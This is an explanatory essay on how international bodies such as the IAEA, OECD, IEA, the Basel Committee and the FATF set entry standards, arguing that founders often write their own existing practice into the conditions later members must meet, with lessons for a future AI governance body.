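# Entry standards written to match the founding members' existing practice

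## How states join international bodies

International bodies are organisations or standing groups that states set up to do together what none can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants, holding oil reserves against a shortage or tracing laundered money. Most have a small group of founding members and a larger group that joined later. The later members usually had to meet an entry standard, a written condition that applicants must satisfy or that existing members weigh before admitting them. The founders wrote this standard, and founders often base such standards on their own laws and institutions. Such a standard may select states that do what the body was set up to ensure, or only states that resemble the founders. This matters for any future body for artificial intelligence (AI), because its designers are likely to borrow from older ones. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in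 *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, name the world's civil aviation, nuclear energy and money-laundering bodies as comparisons for an organisation that would set AI safety standards.

### Founding members

An international body's first rules come from the states that negotiate its founding treaty or, if it has no treaty, from the governments that agree on common guidelines. A founding member is a state that helped write those rules and did not have to apply for membership under them.

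Lawyers draw the line slightly differently, by date. Klabbers (2002), in *Issues of membership*, describes original members as the states that consented to be bound before the founding treaty entered into force, or before some other fixed date. A state can therefore be an original member without having helped write the treaty. Under Article 3 of the United Nations Charter, a state qualified if it had taken part in the San Francisco negotiations or signed a wartime declaration of 1942, and then signed and ratified the Charter. The drafters included the 1942 route for Poland, which could not attend the negotiations but became an original member.

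Founders do not apply for membership, partly because when they sign there is no body to receive an application and there are no members to judge it. Klabbers also mentions a possible justification, that early signatories may carry duties long before the organisation starts work, such as the duty not to defeat its purpose, and deserve something in return. On this account, the distinction between original and later members rarely has great legal significance but brings "certain practical benefits", chiefly that an original member skips the application and that a state admitted to the negotiations faces no further bar. For entry standards, though, these practical benefits matter most. A founder's main hurdle is getting invited to the negotiations, and the negotiators have no need to check one another against the text they are drafting.

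The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out two routes to membership. Any member of the United Nations or its specialised agencies could become an initial member by signing the Statute within ninety days of its opening for signature and then ratifying it. A later applicant can join only if the Agency's Board of Governors and General Conference both judge it "able and willing" to do what membership requires. Both groups have the same obligations, but nobody had to establish that the initial members were able and willing to meet them.

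### What an applicant goes through

Accession is the process by which a state joins a body after its founding. It usually involves an application, a review, negotiation and a decision, though bodies differ considerably in how much weight they give each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies that compare and coordinate their policies, has one of the more demanding procedures. Indonesia's candidacy illustrates it well because the whole process is documented.

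In February 2024 the OECD's Council, where the members take decisions, agreed to open accession discussions with Indonesia. A month later it adopted a roadmap whose stated aim is "convergence" with OECD standards, best policies and best practices (OECD 2024). Indonesia first writes an Initial Memorandum, a self-assessment that compares its laws, policies and practices with every OECD legal instrument in force that applies to all members. Twenty-six committees, covering fields from competition to shipbuilding, then examine the country. Each committee lists the laws and other rules that Indonesia must change before the committee will finish its review, and gives a formal opinion once it is satisfied.

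Indonesia has little room to bargain. It may enter a reservation to an OECD instrument only if that is in line with the practice of existing members, and it must also assess itself against any new instrument the OECD adopts during the process. In the meantime, Indonesian officials may attend most committee discussions but take no part in decisions. At the end, the government submits a Final Statement accepting the obligations of membership, and the Council decides whether to invite Indonesia to join. Article 16 of the OECD's founding convention requires that decision to be unanimous. Accession takes years, and candidates pay their own costs. Romania, another candidate, had 21 of the 25 committee approvals it needed by late February 2026, as Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania obtains 21st approval for OECD accession out of 25 necessary*.

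Negotiation matters far more at the World Trade Organization (WTO). An applicant negotiates market access with individual members, and it also negotiates over farm subsidies. A working party of members combines the results into a package, which it seeks to adopt by consensus, meaning that no member objects. According to *WTO Accessions*, an archived guide to the process, final approval is also by consensus, although the WTO's founding agreement provides for a vote.

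The decision rule affects how much a written condition helps an applicant. The IAEA requires only a simple majority, both on the Board and in the General Conference, so a state that plainly meets the condition can get in over the objections of a few members. Where members decide by consensus or unanimity, one objection keeps out even a state that plainly meets the condition.

### Three ways of admitting states

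Some bodies are open to any state. Article XX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state that did not sign before the treaty took effect to accede "at any time thereafter". Under Article VIII, every party is automatically a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the other parties cannot deprive it of membership. New members face no committee review or vote. Nearly every country has joined, 193 in all according to Syria Direct. Open entry suits a ban that would achieve little if the states with chemical weapons stayed outside it, but it also means that one can infer almost nothing about a state's conduct from its membership. Syria joined under pressure in 2013, and the other members later suspended its voting rights but could not expel it. Compliance then depends on what inspectors and other members can achieve after a state joins.

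Other bodies are open to states that meet written conditions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its members' response to oil shortages, is the clearest case. The IEA's *Membership* page lists what a candidate must have:

- oil reserves that the government can draw on at once, enough to replace 90 days of net imports at the previous year's rate
- a programme to cut national oil use by up to 10%
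- the laws and organisation to run emergency measures at home
- the power to make oil companies report information on request
- the means to contribute its share when the members act together

The International Energy Agency requires its members to hold oil reserves and have a way to restrain consumption because they respond to serious disruptions by putting more oil on the market or reducing their demand. A member that could do neither would have little to offer.

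A candidate must also be a member of the OECD. That condition reflects the IEA's origin inside the OECD in 1974 and has no direct connection with oil. India has asked for full IEA membership, but because it is not in the OECD, it would not qualify under the written terms even if it stored a year's worth of imports. In February 2026, IEA ministers welcomed developments in the talks with India and invited Brazil, which is still an OECD candidate, to begin the accession process. The IEA will therefore at least start work with a country that does not yet meet the OECD condition. The ministers invited only Colombia, which is already in the OECD, to become a member. Even so, Colombia's energy minister said in an account published by the IEA (2026) that the invitation came after more than four years of technical work and policy alignment.

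The OECD is one of the bodies whose members choose whom to admit. Its *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) sets out four criteria: "like-mindedness", being a significant player, mutual benefit, and "global considerations", which concern the overall balance of the membership. It also lists evidence of a country's readiness, much of it adherence to the OECD's own instruments. Meeting the criteria does not entitle a country even to accession discussions, because opening them is the Council's "sole prerogative" and rests on the members' judgement. The members have a decent reason to keep this discretion. The OECD works by consensus and peer review, and a member that rejected its aims could hold up everyone else's business, so some likeness among the members is part of how the organisation functions. However, an applicant can never be sure what would be enough.

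In practice these ways of admitting states overlap. The IEA's Governing Board makes the final decision even on a candidate that meets every condition. Written criteria also often leave room for political judgment, so geopolitical alignment predicts membership better than policy performance does, as Davis (2025) finds in *Who Joins the Club?*.

### Screening and constraining

An entry standard can produce a compliant membership in two ways. It can select states that already comply (screening) or make states change what they do (constraining).

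Suppose that five coastal states found a ferry safety body and require every member to inspect each ferry once a year, as all five already do. Three more states consider joining. State A already inspects every year, so it joins and changes nothing. State B inspects every third year, so it passes a law and hires inspectors in order to join. State C decides not to join because of the cost. The requirement has screened A in and C out, and it has constrained B. A year later, an observer counts seven members, all inspecting annually. The count would be the same if B had already been inspecting annually before it joined, so it doesn't show whether the requirement changed B's practice.

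An observer therefore cannot tell from members' compliance alone which effect was at work, and would need to know what each member would have done without the condition. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) similarly argued that compliance with treaties is often high because states write treaties that require little more than what they would have done anyway. The five ferry founders are an extreme case, since their rule required no change from them.

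Political scientists have tried to separate how much treaties change states' behaviour from how much they select states that already comply. The best-known attempt concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Members that sign it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. Existing members take on this commitment, so it is not strictly an entry condition, but it works rather like one because the IMF prefers governments not to sign until they comply or nearly do. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed restricted such payments in about 26% of the yearly observations, against about 76% for states that had not.

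The timing suggests that the treaty was less powerful than it looks. Among the states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% before signature, starting about four years ahead. With other measurable factors held constant, states within four years of signing were statistically indistinguishable from states that had already signed. Von Stein likens comparing signatories with all other states to testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. After correcting for the unmeasured reasons that lead states to sign, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself had little constraining power.

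Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disagreed with von Stein. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing could make a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. By Simmons and Hopkins's reading, von Stein's method reduced this estimate to 13 points, but they attributed much of the difference to other modelling choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time. With those choices held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about 14 points to 10 for states that had restricted payments most recently, and from about 16 to 13 for states that had gone one year longer without restrictions. When they compared signatories with closely matched non-signatories, their results were close to Simmons's original estimate.

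Simmons and Hopkins's theoretical objection is the more useful one for entry standards. They argued that one commitment can both screen states and constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may later want to break its promise, and having signed gives it a reason not to. State A might be in that position if it ran short of money for ferry inspections five years after joining. Simmons and Hopkins also pointed out that a government that removes its restrictions because it intends to sign is already responding to the treaty.

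The statistical dispute leaves the size of the IMF effect unsettled, but the point about early compliance matters a great deal for accession, where states generally have to change before they get in. State B completed its reform before it joined. Anyone who compared its conduct just before and just after entry would see no change and classify B as a state that already complied. The fair comparison is with what B would have done without the condition, which nobody can observe directly. The best available evidence is probably a reform whose timing and content match the reviewers' demands, such as a law that an applicant amends because an OECD committee has put it on its list.

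### Purpose or likeness

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is one of the bodies with a longer record of applying entry standards. It sets the 40 Recommendations, standards against money laundering and terrorist financing that almost all countries endorse. Countries evaluate one another on how well they carry these out, and a poor evaluation can damage a country's trade, investment and aid prospects, according to the FATF Platform's *FATF Explained*.

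Supplier groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are informal groups of exporting states that coordinate their controls on sensitive goods so that a buyer refused by one exporter on security grounds cannot buy from another.

An applicant to an anti-money-laundering or export-control body might fall short because its banks launder money or its exporters sell to anyone. It might also fall short because it does the required job through different laws and offices from the ones the founders had in mind. Each entry condition should be judged by whether it tests for the body's purpose, as the IEA's oil reserve requirement does, or for likeness to the founders, as the IEA's OECD membership requirement does.

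## What it means for an entry standard to copy the founders' practice

When founders draft an entry standard, the easiest text to agree on is often a description of what they already do. This produces codified practice, a rule or institution that the founders had at home and then made a condition of entry for later members. The condition was usually already law or settled custom among the founders, so they have to change little or nothing to meet it. It also usually specifies how they do the job, such as through a particular office or licence, instead of the result to be achieved.

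### Which feature is essential

The essential condition is that the founders were already doing what the standard requires. Suppose the five ferry states, which already inspect every ferry once a year, also require members to publish an annual accident report in English, which none of the five has ever done. The requirement is easy to meet and prescribes a form, but it doesn't copy the founders' practice, because they have to start publishing along with everybody else.

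Founders who already follow a rule usually pay little extra when it becomes an entry condition. The five states pay their inspectors every year, but they would do so without the ferry body too. Writing the rule down takes away only their freedom to drop it later. Low added cost is therefore more useful as a clue that founders copied their own practice than as part of the definition. Founders who give themselves several years to comply, for example, are probably not copying their own rules.

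Copying the founders' practice can do more damage when the standard names the means of achieving safety. Suppose all five founders have had fewer than one passenger death per million journeys for a decade, and they make that figure the condition in place of the annual inspection. They have still codified their own record, but a state that reaches the same figure by monitoring each ferry continuously with sensors can now join. The inspection rule would have caused a false exclusion, the rejection of a state whose safeguards are adequate.

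The inspection rule is a form condition because it requires a particular law, institution or status. A functional condition, such as the death rate, requires a result and leaves the means open. Product standards vary similarly. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) describes national standards that specify the design or the performance of manufactured goods.

The International Energy Agency's requirement that members belong to the OECD has all three features. The agency's founders were already in the OECD, they had to change nothing to comply, and the requirement is for a status rather than a result. The International Atomic Energy Agency's requirement that a state be able and willing to carry out its obligations does not describe any founder's practice, so it is not a copy, however vague it may be.

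A condition can also copy some founders' existing practice and be new to others. Telling which requires checking, for each founder and each clause, what its domestic law was before the founders agreed on the text and what it changed afterwards.

### Other reasons an applicant may face a harder path

Some standards are demanding even for the states that wrote them. The United States helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention and was one of its original parties, yet it did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023. An applicant may find such a rule just as hard to meet, but the founders did not write it to match what they already did.

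Founders can instead write a rule that they do not fully meet and exempt themselves from part of it. In January 1987 American and British supervisors agreed on a common measure of bank capital, the funds that absorb a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) required banks to deduct intangible assets, such as goodwill, from their capital, but it let American banks go on counting those that their supervisors had already allowed. Readers can find an exemption of this kind in the text, but codified practice is harder to spot because the founders comply in full and the rule looks even-handed.

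Members can also demand more of a newcomer than they have ever done themselves, in which case they have no practice of their own to copy. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its accession protocol committed it to abolish export duties on all goods except those listed and to undergo a special review in each of its first eight years. The founders had neither obligation under the organisation's general rules.

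Finally, members may refuse a state for reasons unrelated to its laws or conduct. In 1947 the Soviet Union would not support Italy and Finland for the United Nations unless the organisation also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Italy and Finland could not have met that condition through reform. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that members may not attach such a condition to their consent, although a breach is hard to prove when a member does not give its reasons. Members can also use a missing law or office as a pretext for this kind of refusal, so it helps to check whether they have overlooked the same gap in a friendlier state.

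### The test date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX(3) of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a harder case. The treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its parties into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to pass on their weapons. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspection. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China.

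The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The American and Soviet governments, which led the drafting, had both tested weapons long before that date, so the definition matched their existing practice and required no change from them. Because it describes a past event, no later state can meet it by changing its conduct. India first exploded a device in 1974, and it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. The definition can therefore exclude states from the privileged status, but it doesn't constrain the conduct of those that qualify.

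There is a good reason for the closed date. The treaty exists to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons, and a definition with no cutoff would have rewarded each new test with recognition. That purpose justifies refusing recognition to later states, but it does not by itself justify lighter duties for the five already recognised.

Article IX(3) is best understood as an exemption that depends on a state's history. It does not follow founding membership exactly, since France and China stayed out of the treaty in 1968 and still received nuclear-weapon-state status when they joined in 1992. It also does not decide who may join the treaty, because any state can join without nuclear weapons. Membership of the treaty has itself become a factor in admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

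### Why founders write down what they already do

The most common reason for copying the founders' practice is familiarity. Officials know their own rules, can draft from them quickly, and already have the forms and trained staff. Expertise also tends to be concentrated in a few places. In finance, the practices that the world comes to regard as best usually originate in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001).

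An existing rule also comes with some proof that it can work. By 1987 the Bank of England had been calculating a risk-based capital ratio for years, so it could tell sceptical colleagues how the calculation worked and what banks had to report. Such a record shows that a rule is workable in the founders' conditions, but not whether resembling the founders is good evidence that another state is safe.

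Founders have a stronger motive to copy their own practice when they want to avoid adjustment costs, the economic and political costs of changing a rule at home. Each government would rather another bear them. In *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner argues that the great powers still dominate international regulation because of the size of their markets, and that domestic interests drive their goals. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he added that globalisation increases the benefits of coordination for large economies but hardly changes their adjustment costs. Other states mostly follow what the large powers agree on, but coordination stays incomplete without that agreement.

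Simmons explains how a rule can spread even when nobody set out to export it. The United States changes a financial regulation for domestic reasons. Its market is so large that reversing the change would be worse for it than trying to get everyone else to change, so it keeps the new rule whatever they do. Other governments may gain by copying the rule, because banks and investors prefer to deal with places that have it. They may instead gain by diverging, which attracts business that the rule forbids or makes expensive.

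The United States' next step depends on whether the foreign response harms it. If lax rules abroad would cause harm but other governments have reason to copy the American rules anyway, market pressure brings about most of the harmonisation, and an international body need only supply information and technical help. If those governments have reason to diverge, the United States applies political pressure, often through a body that can monitor and punish. If the response does no harm, the United States has little reason to invest in a body. Simmons concludes that the dominant centres imposed the decisions behind most financial harmonisation in the 1980s and 1990s, and that negotiation afterwards was "merely splitting hairs".

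Büthe and Mattli disagree with Drezner about the source of influence. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they argued that a state's influence in private international rule-making depends on how well its domestic standards organisations fit together with the international ones, not on its economic power. On this view, a mid-sized economy with well-organised standards bodies can get its rules adopted, while a larger economy with badly organised ones has to follow. Büthe and Mattli studied private organisations, whereas Drezner is concerned mainly with governments. Governments negotiate who may join an international body, so Drezner's account probably fits the main terms of entry better. Technical annexes, which expert committees tend to draft, may be closer to what Büthe and Mattli describe.

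Advantage over competitors is the least respectable motive. Mattli and Büthe count national product standards among the most important non-tariff barriers to trade. A firm that already builds to the standard changes nothing, while its foreign rival has to redesign the product or leave the market. The same logic applies to banks, and the negotiations over their capital requirements are unusually well documented.

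### From a two-country agreement to the Basel Accord

The Basel Accord of 1988 is a good case for studying how founders export their rules. Two countries agreed on a text, ten more negotiated over it, and the rest of the world received it more or less finished. The accord is not an entry standard, however, because no state had to meet it to join anything.

The Accord requires an international bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight for its risk:

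capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

An ordinary company loan of $100 million has a weight of 100% and needs $8 million of capital. A mortgage of the same size has a weight of 50% and needs $4 million.

European supervisors were the first to tie capital standards to risk. France introduced such a standard in 1979 and the Bank of England in 1980, and West German rules recognised some differences in risk by 1985, according to *The Risk-based Capital Agreement* (1987), an article in the quarterly review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American supervisors still compared capital with total assets, so a bank needed as much capital against a government bond as against a company loan. Their guidelines also did not systematically account for guarantees and other off-balance-sheet commitments.

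Pressure for change in Washington came largely from the Latin American debt crisis. The nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund another $8.4 billion, but demanded tighter capital rules for American banks in exchange. The banks protested that they already faced tough competition from foreign banks with looser rules, especially Japanese ones. Congress then tied the higher requirements to an international agreement. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a common capital minimum of 5%, without risk weights, to other central bank governors. They rejected it, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*.

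The American supervisors published their own risk-weighted scheme in January 1986. Most commenters supported it in principle, but many complained that foreign competitors would not be subject to it. That autumn the supervisors put the scheme aside and began work on a joint version with the Bank of England. The two sides defined capital differently and compromised on two classes, one that counted without limit and one that counted only up to a ceiling.

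UK and US regulators announced the agreement on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's notice, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), described the approach as similar in many respects to existing British practice and to the American proposal of 1986. The Bank hoped that Japan and the other large economies of the Group of Ten would follow.

Talks with Japan had already begun when, in April, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve rich countries, considered extending the agreement to all its members. The committee had been working on a common measure of capital for several years, and the bilateral deal had bypassed that work. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* describes the deal as a fait accompli that greatly accelerated the negotiations. The committee published its own framework on 10 December 1987, invited comments from supervisors worldwide,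 and issued the final Accord in July 1988. It made some changes but declined others that it judged would weaken the emphasis on high-quality capital or upset competitive neutrality. Banks had until 1992 to reach the minimum.

Simmons credits the United States with the regulatory innovation, which is only partly right. Britain and France already weighted assets by risk, and the United States adopted the method late. American participation extended the method's reach, because other banking centres could not easily ignore a rule that covered both New York and London.

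### Who adjusted and why they agreed

The Accord departed from existing practice even in the two countries that started it. American supervisors had to rethink their definition of capital and start counting off-balance-sheet business. The Bank of England dropped its highest risk weights, 150% and 200%, though this relaxed its rules.

The 8% minimum was hard for several members to meet. The committee's calculations showed French and Japanese banks falling short of the ratios under discussion, while Swiss banks seemed likely to have no trouble. American and British banks could reach them only by counting subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays after its other creditors. In January 1987 their supervisors had said that such debt with a fixed maturity clearly fell short of primary capital. The Accord let banks count it as supplementary capital, up to half the value of their core capital.

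Japan's dispute was about hidden reserves. Japanese banks held large blocks of company shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and their supervisors let them count 70% of the unrealised gain as capital. The American and British standards counted none. The final standard allowed 45%. For a bank that had paid ¥100 billion for shares now worth ¥300 billion, the capital from its ¥200 billion gain fell from ¥140 billion to at most ¥90 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, the lost ¥50 billion would have supported ¥625 billion of ordinary company loans.

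Scholars disagree about the purpose of the bargain. Kapstein attributed it to American and British leadership and a growing recognition of the risks in banking. Banks shared these risks because they lend so heavily to one another. Simmons reports that claims on other banks averaged about 58% of total assets between 1983 and 1997 in the countries that supplied figures, so one failure could deprive many other banks of funds. On this reading, Japan bore part of the burden of making the system safer, which also benefited Japanese banks.

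Oatley and Nabors stressed competition and the American interest in a level playing field. Congress wanted safer banks, but the banks did not want to lose business to Japan. An international rule let American politicians meet the demand for safer banks while passing part of the cost abroad. Oatley later wrote that international financial regulation has little to do with correcting market failures.

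The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of American motives. American banks complained about foreign competitors before the supervisors went to London, and the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) lists reducing competitive inequality as one of its two fundamental objectives, alongside banking stability. But American motives do not explain why the Europeans agreed. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* summarises work by the historian Alexis Drach, who found that most European countries wanted stronger banks and common rules for their own reasons.

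It is also doubtful that the plan to shift costs to Japan worked, at least at first. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63% in wealth, while shareholders of other banks saw no significant effect, and concluded that the Accord had not removed the Japanese banks' pricing advantage. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and the value of the banks' hidden reserves depended on Japanese share prices, which fell after 1989. Ito and Sasaki, in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt and cut their lending. Japanese banks did have to adjust substantially, but much of the adjustment came later, through a market fall that the negotiators had not planned.

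Countries outside the committee had the least say. More than 100 eventually adopted the standards, although nothing obliged them to. Bernard Fraser, governor of Australia's central bank, explained in 1995 that once the large economies had such rules, banks elsewhere risked looking inferior without them.

The Accord also sorted borrowers by whether their country belonged to the OECD, as all twelve of the committee's countries already did. The first American proposal had given lower weights to claims on the governments and banks of countries on an International Monetary Fund list of industrial economies. Critics called this arbitrary because the list was based on economic structure rather than ability to repay. The committee could not agree on a better way to rank countries, and its framework of December 1987 largely avoided the question. The final Accord let banks hold no capital against loans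 to OECD governments but generally required capital against foreign-currency loans to other governments, regardless of their repayment records.

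## The Financial Action Task Force: founders' rules as the world standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer test case than the Basel Accord for the use of founders' rules as entry terms, because applicants must endorse standards that its first members wrote. It also publicly names countries that fall far short of those standards, whether or not they are members.

The standards began as the Forty Recommendations of 1990. These set out how governments should fight money laundering, which means disguising criminal income so that its owner can spend or invest it openly. Roughly half of the founders had laws that didn't match the text when it appeared, so they had not simply written down what they already did.

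### Where the Forty Recommendations came from

The leaders of the Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) and the president of the European Commission set up the task force in July 1989, mainly because they were alarmed by the drug trade. According to the FATF (1990), they invited eight more countries for their expertise and their experience of laundering: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. With the Commission, that made sixteen founding members. None of the fifteen countries was a developing country. *The International Attack on Money Laundering* (1991), a legal survey of the period, reports that the fifteen had chartered more than 80% of the world's 500 largest banks.

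The group published its report in April 1990, nine months after the summit. It worked quickly partly because much of the material already existed. Its definition of laundering closely follows the United Nations drug convention signed in Vienna in 1988, which requires parties to criminalise laundering drug money and provides for confiscating the proceeds. Delegates from 108 countries had negotiated that convention over five years, so the rich countries did not invent the duty to criminalise laundering.

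The banking rules had a narrower origin. In December 1988 the Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that wrote the capital accord, asked banks to identify their customers, turn away suspicious business and cooperate with the police. The committee acknowledged that supervisors in its member countries had different responsibilities for suppressing money laundering. All twelve countries on the committee also sat on the task force, so the same governments drew up principles for their own banks and then recommended similar ones to all other countries.

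### What the founders already did in 1990

No country had made laundering drug money a crime before 1986. In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientist Jason Sharman says this of all money laundering, but Italy had made it an offence in 1978 to exchange the proceeds of robbery, extortion or kidnapping. The United States and Britain passed laws against money laundering in 1986, followed by Australia and France in 1987. Canadian and Luxembourg laws took effect in 1989, and Italy extended its offence to drug money in March 1990, weeks before the task force reported.

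| Position in the fifteen founding countries, spring 1990 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Laundering drug money already a specific crime | Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Luxembourg, United Kingdom, United States |
| Bill awaiting adoption | Belgium, Germany, Switzerland |
| No specific offence | Austria, Japan, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |

The European entries follow a count that *The International Attack on Money Laundering* takes from an annex to the task force's report. Spain is a borderline case, because since 1988 it had punished people who knowingly profited from someone else's drug dealing. Elsewhere, older laws against receiving stolen goods could be used against some launderers. Even so, seven or eight of the fifteen countries already met the rule that every country should have a laundering offence. The British government told Parliament that its 1986 Act "already makes drug money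 laundering an offence" (Hansard, 1990), while the Japanese and Austrian governments had to draft a new offence.

Far fewer founders required banks to report suspicious customers. Australia had the clearest duty, under a 1988 law that described a suspicious transaction as one that gives the dealer "a feeling of apprehension or mistrust". American bank regulators required banks to refer suspected crimes to the authorities, but Congress did not give the Treasury a general power to demand such reports until 1992. British law protected bankers who reported a suspicion and could penalise those who kept helping the customer, but it did not impose a separate duty to report until 1994. France introduced compulsory reporting in July 1990, three months after the Recommendations.

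The drafters got round this disagreement by writing that banks should be "permitted or required" to report their suspicions. A country that merely allowed reports already complied, and only a country whose secrecy laws forbade them had to change anything. Two years later, the group had grown to 26 governments and two regional organisations. About a quarter of the members required reports, while others only permitted them and some still prohibited them, according to a self-assessment in the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992). In about half of the members, a bank was free to warn the customer that it was passing information to the authorities.

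The United States and Australia could not persuade the other members to adopt their rule that banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, in each country's own dollars, whether or not it looked suspicious. Some members wanted every country to do the same, but critics thought this would be costly and of little use to investigators, and the final text only asked countries to consider it. Cost was a concern in the United States too, where the House of Representatives rejected a bill to record international wire transfers because compliance would have cost an estimated $350 million a year.

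The Recommendations therefore largely codified what the United States, Britain and Australia already did, but they matched practice in Japan, Austria and the Netherlands poorly. In April 1990 even the oldest of the drug-money laws was less than four years old. The founders turned a recent experiment by some of them into a common rule, and where they disagreed, they usually worded it loosely enough for everyone to sign.

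It is harder to say how far the Recommendations caused the changes that followed. The Belgian, German and Swiss bills had already been proposed. A scandal over a billion-dollar laundering operation had forced the Swiss justice minister to resign, and Luxembourg legislated after an American sting caught a bank based there handling drug money. A European directive then legally bound the Community's members, and the 18 FATF governments in the Community or the wider European Economic Area had to comply with it before 1 January 1993.

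Austria's abolition of anonymous savings accounts is better evidence that the group could constrain a founder. The Recommendations ruled out anonymous accounts from the start, yet Austrian banks went on offering passbooks that required no name. In February 2000 the other members threatened to suspend Austria that June unless it acted, and Austria agreed to abolish the passbooks. The reform closely matched the demand in content and timing, though it came ten years after the Recommendations first required it.

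### Terms for later members

The FATF hardly tested the countries that joined in its first enlargement. In December 1990 the G7 invited Denmark, Finland, Greece, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal and Turkey, and Iceland and Singapore followed in 1991. The FATF then included every OECD country and other major financial centres, and it stopped growing for the time being. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had no law against money laundering in 1990, and Turkey did not make it a crime until late 1996. OECD membership or being a large financial centre seems to have mattered more for admission than having any particular safeguard.

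Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, which joined in June 2000, had to meet written conditions, which the Commonwealth lists in a guide for its own members. A candidate had to be strategically important, commit to implementing the Recommendations within three years, undergo evaluations and take an active part in a regional body. It also had to have "already made" the laundering of money from drugs and other serious crimes an offence, and to have required its financial institutions to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. Japan, a founder, had extended its own laundering offence beyond drug money only in 1999. Canada, another founder, did not require banks to report suspicious transactions until late 2001, more than a year after the three newcomers joined.

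Today's procedure gives an applicant more time but checks more. The country's ministers must first endorse the current Recommendations in writing, agree to a full evaluation and promise to support the group's work, according to the FATF. The FATF's president then leads a visit to the ministers, members of parliament and agencies concerned. The visitors check that the commitment is real and judge whether the country can reach satisfactory technical compliance within three years, meaning that its laws and institutions match the text. They look particularly at five Recommendations:

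- Recommendation 3, to make money laundering a crime
- Recommendation 5, to make the financing of terrorism a crime
- Recommendation 10, to have financial institutions identify their customers and the people behind them
- Recommendation 11, to have them keep records
- Recommendation 20, to have them report suspicious transactions

If the report on the visit is favourable, the Plenary (the meeting of all members) may invite the country to attend as an observer. The country can become a member only after a successful evaluation. Indonesia became an observer in 2018 and a member in 2023.

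The five Recommendations bear directly on laundering, because police cannot easily follow money if a bank doesn't know its customer or has thrown away the records. The Recommendations are still mostly form conditions. A country can have all five laws and enforce none of them, so the evaluation also examines results. The visitors also consider the country's progress in assessing its own laundering risks. Ministerial endorsement, by contrast, tests political commitment. It is easy to give, but a government that has signed will find it harder to complain later about rules it had no part in writing.

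"Strategic importance" depends mainly on size. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review by a Norwegian-based anti-corruption centre, lists a large population, a large economy and a developed banking sector, along with adherence to global financial standards. The FATF's membership policy has also mentioned the openness of a country's financial sector and its laundering risks. The preference for size makes sense because large sums pass through large banking systems, and a group without the main financial centres would achieve little. But a small country such as Vanuatu cannot become strategically important by supervising its banks better, and would have little prospect of a seat even if it carried out every Recommendation perfectly.

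### How the rules reached countries that did not write them

Most countries do not apply to join the FATF. They belong to one of nine regional bodies that evaluate their members against the same Recommendations, and a poor evaluation can put a country on a public list. Under the rules for the last round of evaluations, the FATF examined a country that scored badly on several key Recommendations. These were the five entry Recommendations and the one on terrorist sanctions. Low marks for results could also trigger an examination. The country then had a year to improve before it risked being publicly identified.

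The FATF's "grey list" names countries that have agreed to a plan for correcting serious weaknesses, and its "black list" names countries against which it calls for extra checks or countermeasures. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list.

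Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but foreign banks treat it as a warning to take more care, and some move their business elsewhere. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper on 89 emerging and developing economies, estimated that capital inflows fell on average by 7.6% of GDP after a listing. The estimate is rough, because the effect of a listing is hard to separate from the effect of the problems that led to it.

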